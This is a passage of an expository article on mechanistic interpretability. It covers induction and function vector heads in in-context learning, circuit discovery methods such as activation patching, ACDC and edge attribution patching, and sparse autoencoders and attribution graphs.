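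*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports this account in a still simpler model, reduced to 19 quantities. Three of these grew large and together formed an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head emerged in much the same way and slightly sooner. These results support the 2022 claim that the sudden fall in loss comes from the formation of induction circuits, at least on artificial tasks where the answer is always in the prompt. Natural text is harder to analyse. Induction heads form very early in training on it, whatever the model's size, but according to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), earlier work left it unclear when and why they form.

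Singh and colleagues also found that several heads in the second layer did induction and that their effects added up. The model was about 98% accurate both when only the strongest head was kept and when only that head was ablated. An experimenter who ablated one head and saw little change could therefore wrongly conclude that the head did nothing.

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) tested eight small models by removing the head with the highest induction score and measuring how well each model still copied repeated material. In three models, removing this head did more damage than removing any of 24 random heads. In the GPT-2 models the effect was weak or not significant. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia-70m, for example, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head.

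This result shows that a large drop after an ablation is poor evidence that the removed part was the main mechanism. It doesn't show that MLP blocks perform induction, because an MLP block is a much larger part of a model than one head, and later layers may rely on its output for many purposes. The result is consistent with the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context copying in small models, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that they are the main mechanism in models with MLP blocks.

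### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, extended the ablations to larger models and measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching alone, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3% with averages over ordinary text. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

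In some of their tasks the model had to label strings of letters "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as X H X H, and "Bar" if they did not. In others the pattern was a pair of categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The prompts for these never repeated the query's own words in the same pairing of categories, so literal copying of an earlier line would not do. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ten examples, where guessing would score 50:

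| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word categories | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word categories | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

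On established language tasks, they measured how much a model gained from ten examples compared with none. Removing 1% of heads, chosen from the induction heads, from Llama-3-8B cut this gain by 63.8% when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task, removing induction heads made the model do worse with examples than without. Hate-speech detection was an exception, where removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

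Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama-3-8B, this usually hurt performance about as much as removing the heads, or somewhat less. In InternLM2-20B, it hurt performance more than removing them did. On repeated letters, for instance, blocking this attention in 3% of heads reduced accuracy to 61.2%, while removing the same heads left it at 72.5%.

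These results provided the causal evidence from large models that the 2022 thesis had lacked, using the more common measure of in-context learning. But in all of these tasks, the possible answers were labels already shown in the examples. Crosbie and Shutova also pointed out that such an ablation cannot show whether other mechanisms contribute. The heads they removed might also have been doing something besides induction.

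### Function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt tested that possibility. The rival mechanism was the function vector head, whose output carries a summary of the task shown by the examples. Their method for finding these heads, which comes from earlier work by Todd and colleagues, is a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task, and average a head's output over them.
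2. Shuffle the answers among the examples in a prompt, so that it no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by the average, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

In symbols, for head h, task t and correct answer y,

score(h, t) = P(y | shuffled prompt, output of h set to its average for t) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

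The final score is an average over prompts and tasks. A high value means the head's output alone can partly restore the model's performance on a task that the prompt no longer shows.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 45 tasks. They used 26 tasks to score the heads and held out the other 19 to measure accuracy after ablation. Each prompt had ten examples.

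The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores were mostly not the 2% with the highest function vector scores. In seven models the two groups had no head in common, and in the rest they overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores were still correlated: a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of the heads in its model, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that carry task summaries.

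When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. Removing function vector heads hurt accuracy more, especially in larger models. They then repeated the experiment, sparing induction heads that were also in the top 2% for function vectors, and function vector heads that were also in the top 2% for induction. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function vector heads still hurt it seriously. The two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

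The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from that of Olsson and colleagues mainly because of the choice of measure. That can't explain their disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. For that disagreement, they point to heads with both high induction scores and high function vector scores. The attention-blocking experiment doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it also stopped the chosen heads from attending to the labels in the examples, which a head that summarises the task may need to do.

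If one head does both jobs, excluding it also leaves its contribution to induction untested. The experiment therefore shows that larger models can do these tasks without the heads that do induction and little else, as long as the function vector heads remain. Induction may still play a part in how the function vector heads work. The 2022 account of the token-loss difference remains largely supported, but the evidence undermines the inference from that measure to in-context learning in general.

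Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations with exclusions on new models in 2026 and again found that few-shot scores depended more on function vector heads, while the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. They compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with a grown model, which duplicated its layers during training, and a looped model, which ran some of its layers twice. When they removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that had formed before the first duplication. How much a model relies on induction therefore depends partly on how engineers build it, even among models of similar depth trained on the same text.

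*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function vector heads into writers and cancellers, which push the model's output in opposite directions. This opposition appeared in three Pythia models on two families of rules. An experiment that removes both kinds of head together measures only their net effect.

### Whether one kind of head grows out of the other

Even if finished models rely mainly on function vector heads, induction may have been a necessary stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose,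 but no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations. Induction heads may be an early version of function vector heads, with training replacing the induction mechanism once a better one is available. Or function vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall as their attention serves more uses. They prefer the first explanation, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still greatly harms in-context learning. However, it doesn't account for certain function vector heads that never had high induction scores. They propose suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

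Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters in the usual way, and another whose loss left out every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. This removed 31.7% of the training signal, the part that an induction circuit could most easily learn from. The second model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the first's, and its induction heads were fewer and weaker. A third model, whose loss left out an equal number of random positions, showed no such effect. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model repeated random tokens correctly 93.7% of the time, the model with random omissions 93.5%, and the model trained without the repeated pairs 13.3%.

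Abstractive few-shot learning remained even though the phase change disappeared. Across 34 tasks, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the model trained without the usual pressure to copy averaged 19.5%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. Excluding such examples lowered the ordinary model's average to 15.1% and raised the other's to 22.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time, and function vector heads still formed in the model without the usual pressure to copy. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7% under the stricter test, which suggests that it had mostly been copying labels.

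The results count against the idea that few-shot learning requires the sudden formation of strong induction circuits. They do not prove that function vector heads can form with no induction at all, because the accuracies are low, the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, and the second model still had some induction heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) takes the opposite approach and uses training data that amplifies induction.

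The same experiment suggests that the loss measure had been tracking copying. In the ordinary model, the token-loss difference jumped early in training, as it had in 2022. In the model with less pressure to copy, it got worse as training went on, even though that model was learning abstractive tasks. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On those texts, the ordinary model's score did not jump suddenly either, and it did not differ significantly from the other model's.

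## How circuits are found

The test on repeated random tokens works because researchers already know what induction heads do. For most behaviours, they don't know which parts of the model matter or what those parts would look like, so they search by altering something inside the model and measuring how the output changes.

### Activation patching

GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the parts responsible, researchers pair this clean prompt with a corrupted prompt of the same length that lacks the information needed for the answer. Changing the second "John" to "Sally", for example, leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Activation patching then takes three runs:

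1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but replace one component's output with the value saved from the other prompt. Later layers compute as usual from there.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the log of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so a component that raises both logits equally has no effect on it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences of this kind. At that value, the correct name is about 35 times as likely as the other.

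The replacement can go in either direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noising, which puts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary, from denoising, which puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the answer, noising one changes nothing, but denoising one restores the answer. If the answer depends on both heads, noising one destroys it, and denoising one doesn't bring it back.

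In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) give an example from a transformer that classifies sounds. They ran it on a recording of rain and replaced the first MLP block's output with the output saved from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The "vacuum cleaner" logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model's prediction changed to "vacuum cleaner".

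A patched output reaches every later layer, so this experiment cannot show which connection carried the effect. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate a single connection. To test whether an early head directly influences a later head's query, for instance, they save the activations for both prompts and then do two more runs. In the first, they put the early head's corrupted output into the clean prompt, hold all other heads at their clean outputs, and record the later head's resulting query. In the second, they run the clean prompt with only that head's query replaced by the recorded one and measure the logit difference. Any effect must have reached the later head without passing through another head, although it may have passed through MLP blocks.

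### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

To ablate a component, an experimenter has to choose what to put in place of its output a(x) on prompt x:

- zero ablation: a(x) ← 0
- mean ablation: a(x) ← the average of a over a set of reference prompts
- resampled ablation: a(x) ← a(x′), the value from another prompt x′

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output. If the output is always close to some large constant vector, later layers may depend on that constant, and removing it then damages the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead.

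Averaging activations over reference prompts removes whatever varies across the prompts and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over ordinary task sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. They also averaged only within the same sentence template, to preserve grammatical information.

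A mean activation can still be a vector the model never produces. Resampling avoids this by using a value from a real run on another prompt, but it removes only what differs between the two prompts. In 2022 Chan and colleagues advised against replacing activations with zeros or means, because either can take a model outside its normal range of activations. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report this advice but consider means a reasonable substitute for resampling in practice.

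### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used these tools to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification. One way to solve it is to list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit they found consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

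| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Tell the name movers to avoid "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it |
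| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly replace the name movers when these are ablated |

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first used path patching from each head to the logits. Corrupting the three name movers lowered the logit difference, and corrupting the two negative name movers raised it. To check that the name movers copy, they computed what each would write if it attended fully to a name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. They traced the values these heads read back to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys back to the previous-token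 heads.

The induction heads find their target in the usual way, but the model uses the result differently. Ordinary induction would predict "went" after the second "John", whereas this circuit uses the fact that "John" has occurred before, and where. Wang and colleagues separated information about the name from information about its position by patching the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads. Bringing in outputs from sentences with different position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with other names in the same positions reduced it by less than 8% as much. The heads therefore mainly pass on the name's position, though the researchers did not work out how the induction heads encode it.

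They also found no significant effect through the induction heads' queries, so the alternative route that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, in which an earlier head changes the induction head's query, does not seem to matter for this task.

Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, a surprisingly small drop, because backup heads took over their function. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A search that tests one head at a time in an otherwise intact model can miss heads that contribute only after others are ablated.

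The account is also incomplete. It covers only attention heads, but ablating every MLP block after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when the researchers ablated all the other heads.

### Removing edges one at a time

Tracing a circuit by hand takes many experiments, each of which someone has to choose. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the size of the parts. ACDC then starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each component it takes the incoming edges in turn, replaces what an edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, and removes the edge for good if

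D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

Here G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph, and D is the KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are equal. The threshold τ determines how small the circuit gets.

ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and must continue it with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. Induction had no complete earlier circuit to compare with, so Conmy and colleagues measured how closely circuits of different sizes matched the full model's predictions. ACDC did somewhat better than two older methods once circuits had more than about 20 edges.

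ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms built into their weights, it did poorly with corrupted values but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers, and found them only with very small thresholds. In one case, the order in which it tried the edges changed the result. It is also slow, because it has to run the model again for every candidate edge.

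### Estimating all edges from one gradient

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaced these runs with an estimate. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an internal value changes, and one backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all internal values. Multiplying a value's gradient by the size of a change to that value estimates the effect on the output. This method is called attribution patching when it is applied to single components. Syed and colleagues applied it to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP).

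Let z_u be component u's output on the clean prompt and z′_u its output on the corrupted one. A later component v reads a sum of earlier outputs, so corrupting the edge from u to v changes v's input by z′_u − z_u. The estimated effect on the loss L, which can be the logit difference with its sign reversed, is

EAP(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. The method ranks the edges by the size of this score and keeps the top ones. It needs two forward runs and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges the model has. Testing the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small one by one takes that many forward runs.

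EAP matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, but its scores were poor estimates of the true patching effects. On a task about completing Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in those effects and were about twice too large. Syed and colleagues therefore recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. They also warn that EAP cannot use KL divergence as its measure. An unchanged model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so the gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero.

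### Where one gradient fails

The same problem occurs wherever the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is tanh(x), an S-shaped function that flattens out near 1, and x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting x lowers the output from about 0.995 to 0. But the slope at x = 3 is only 0.0099, so the estimated change is 3 × 0.0099, or about 0.03. The slope at x = 0 is 1, so estimating from the corrupted prompt gives a change of 3, which is too large.

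Averaging the slope along the whole path from 0 to 3 and multiplying by 3 gives exactly the true change. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, which Hanna and colleagues combined with EAP to make EAP-IG:

EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_(k=1…m) ∂L/∂(input of v), computed at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)

Here e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, so each step runs the model on a blend of the two. The sum approximates the average, and the approximation improves with more steps:

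| Estimate of the change in tanh(x) | Size |
|---|---|
| True change | 0.995 |
| Slope at the clean value | 0.03 |
| Average of 5 slopes | 0.70 |
| Average of 50 slopes | 0.97 |

Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which takes about five times as many gradient computations as EAP. A variant that blends each layer's activations instead of the embeddings also multiplies the number of computations by the number of layers.

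The repair is less exact in a real network than in this example. EAP-IG blends the entire prompt, while the experiment it approximates changes a single edge. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's, but they correlated better with those effects and ranked the few most important edges more accurately. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low.

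Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to the layers after the patched component. If δ is the change in a component's activation, then

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the component's own activation function, but this had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole remaining network. Zhang and Wang compute the second term for the whole network at the cost of one more backward pass, and can split the change into several smaller steps. In the tanh example, one correction raises the estimate only from 0.03 to 0.12, while five corrected steps give 0.98.

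They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | One gradient | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

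A single correction can overshoot, as it did in Pythia-410M, and even five corrected steps barely helped with factual recall. On smaller models, integrating the gradient separately for every head works about as well as the five corrected steps, but on an 8-billion-parameter model it would take roughly 25 days per task on one GPU.

Such errors can hide part of an induction circuit. Head 4.11, one of the two previous-token heads in the indirect object circuit, ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. Plain attribution patching still recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads, so it is a reasonable way to make a first list of candidates.

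### How the methods compare

Agreement with circuits found by hand is a weak standard, since people make mistakes too. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods by how well their circuits reproduce the full model. Its tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and its four main models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. For each method the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size, ablates everything else with values from corrupted prompts, and compares the logit difference with the full model's. One score, the circuit-model distance, averages the gap over all sizes, and zero is best:

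| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

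The learned-mask method gives every edge an adjustable weight and trains the weights to keep few edges while changing the output little. EAP-IG did best on average, but plain EAP came close and sometimes did better. Choosing whole components did badly because each one brings all its outgoing edges with it. Dashes mark methods that needed too much time or memory.

Patching edges one at a time measures each edge's effect exactly, while EAP only estimates it, yet patching did much worse on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it takes so much compute. They also point out that testing each edge alone may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once. EAP also scores each edge separately, so this limitation can't fully explain why patching did worse.

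Later entries improved on these results mainly by combining or filtering existing scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask. Another recomputed EAP-IG scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign. The filtered circuits had some of the lowest distances, such as 0.01 for indirect objects in Qwen-2.5. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, their distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) introduces another method and reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

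The benchmark's other score, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits with a larger logit difference, even when that difference exceeds the full model's. The averaging team did best on this measure. The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found when it compared MAttr with JuntaLearner, a method designed to account for interactions between components. Across twelve combinations of model and task, MAttr had the higher performance ratio, mostly because its circuits produced larger logit differences than the full model, while JuntaLearner's circuits stayed much closer to the full model's behaviour.

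Repeated searches can find different circuits for the same task, and the benchmark scores do not measure this variation. Bayat Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models copy the continuation of a repeated sequence, so that A B C D … A B C should lead to D. They ran ACDC repeatedly on prompts grouped by how common their tokens were in the training data. The runs selected different edges, even when the tokens were equally common, but the resulting circuits performed the same computation. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the frequency groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

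### What paired prompts rule out

ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all need a corrupted version of every clean prompt, and the choice of corruption partly determines what they find. If a component u has the same activation on both prompts (z′_u = z_u), its EAP score is zero however much the model depends on it. A head that detects that a name should come next behaves the same way in both versions of the Mary and John sentence, so it won't appear in the circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that replacing a name with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random one.

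The two prompts also have to line up token by token. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are single tokens. The benchmark excludes Gemma and Qwen from its arithmetic task because they split numbers into separate digits.

These requirements suit short sentences with one correct next word. They are much harder to meet for open-ended answers, long conversations or behaviours such as flattery, where it is unclear which minimal change would remove the behaviour and leave everything else alone. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, attribute the field's reliance on a few standard tasks to the difficulty of making prompt pairs. Eleven of the thirteen discovery methods in their CircuitKIT library need such pairs. The library can build corrupted prompts from templates, but someone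 still has to decide what the templates should change.

The other two methods use only clean prompts. Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network. *IBCircuit* (2026) trains a mask to preserve the model's behaviour while letting through as little information as possible. It recovered the known indirect object circuit better than the methods it was compared with, but did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than, possibly because that task has many correct answers. Working without prompt pairs lets researchers study more behaviours, but it removes the contrast that specifies which part of a behaviour to explain.

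## Heads, neurons and learned features as units of a circuit

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLP blocks. These units are convenient because the architecture defines them, but they are coarse. One head can perform several functions, and each MLP block in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, so an edge into a block shows where information went but reveals little about its content. To get a more informative diagram, researchers can use single neurons, train a second network to find better units, or train the model itself so that its circuits become smaller.

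### Why a neuron may respond to unrelated things

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, like the neuron described in *Zoom In* that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One possible cause, which is harmless, is that the features lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron responds to both features, but rotating the axes separates the features perfectly because the directions are perpendicular.

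The superposition hypothesis gives a different cause, which is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation vector as

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

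where f_i is the strength of feature i and w_i is its direction. Reading along one direction then picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active at the same time, which is called interference.

Interference does little harm if features are rarely active. Suppose two features with nonnegative strengths f₁ and f₂ share a single dimension, with h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder can estimate f₁ as h when h is positive and f₂ as −h when h is negative, and set the other estimate to zero. If f₁ = 0.8 and f₂ = 0, then h = 0.8 and both estimates are right. If f₁ = 0.8 and f₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3 and both are wrong. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, though, both are active on only one input in 10,000. Shi and colleagues note that the share of variance this decoder leaves unexplained approaches zero as the features become rarer, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each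 feature's variance unexplained.

A neuron may also seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. The discussion of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, which rises in situations that look unrelated to someone who has never heard of it. Researchers could understand such a neuron with a better description, but if superposition makes the neuron polysemantic, they first have to find the hidden directions.

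### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is the direction of a learned feature, and f_i(x) is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. The vector b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises the size of the error and the total strength of the active features. Training determines the features, and researchers label them afterwards, mainly by reading the texts on which each is most active.

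A transcoder is structured like an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. Because it approximates the block's computation, researchers can use it to trace how earlier features produce later ones.

A model may not use a feature even if people can interpret it. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Claims about features therefore need to be tested with interventions, as claims about heads do.

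### Circuits made of learned features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied the patching methods to these smaller units. They inserted autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and treated every feature and error term as a node. They estimated each node's patching effect from gradients averaged over ten steps, much as EAP-IG does. They kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold, then selected edges in the same way.

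They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, with pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The measure m was the difference in log probability between the two verb forms, and

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's average preference for the right verb.

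In Pythia-70M, a feature circuit of about 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 and 50,000. The comparison somewhat favors feature circuits because they include error nodes, which are whole vectors and can carry far more information than a neuron. Performance collapsed when the residual stream's error nodes were removed. The evaluation also excluded the first third of each circuit, since early nodes respond to particular words that the test sentences did not share.

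The circuits that they explained in detail were smaller still. For sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has", an 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M contained features that detect whether the subject is singular and others that promote the matching verb form. The model uses a third group, which detects the end of the relative clause, to move the subject's grammatical number to the position where it predicts the verb. This account is easy to follow, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

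### How an attribution graph is made

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that explains a model's output on a single prompt and needs no corrupted version of it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.
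2. Build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's output for that of every MLP block. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.
3. Correct the replacement for one prompt. The researchers add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. They also freeze the attention patterns and the layer-normalisation factors at the values from the original model.
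4. Compute the edges. With those values frozen, a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from s to t is a_s · w_(s→t), where a_s is the strength of feature s and w_(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t.
5. Prune the graph. An algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along every path and discards the weakest. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
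6. Label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

After step 3 the corrected replacement matches the original exactly because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder missed, so the match is no evidence that the two work alike. An error node has no inputs, so tracing stops there. In one request for malware, written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not determine what triggered the model's refusal.

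### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. One was a learned association between Dallas and Austin. On the other, longer route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

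The researchers then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. They also took the "California" features from a version of the prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that answer, so the model must use the intermediate step.

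Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as success cases, and even in these the graph captures only a small part of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues checked the method more broadly by comparing the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over later layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

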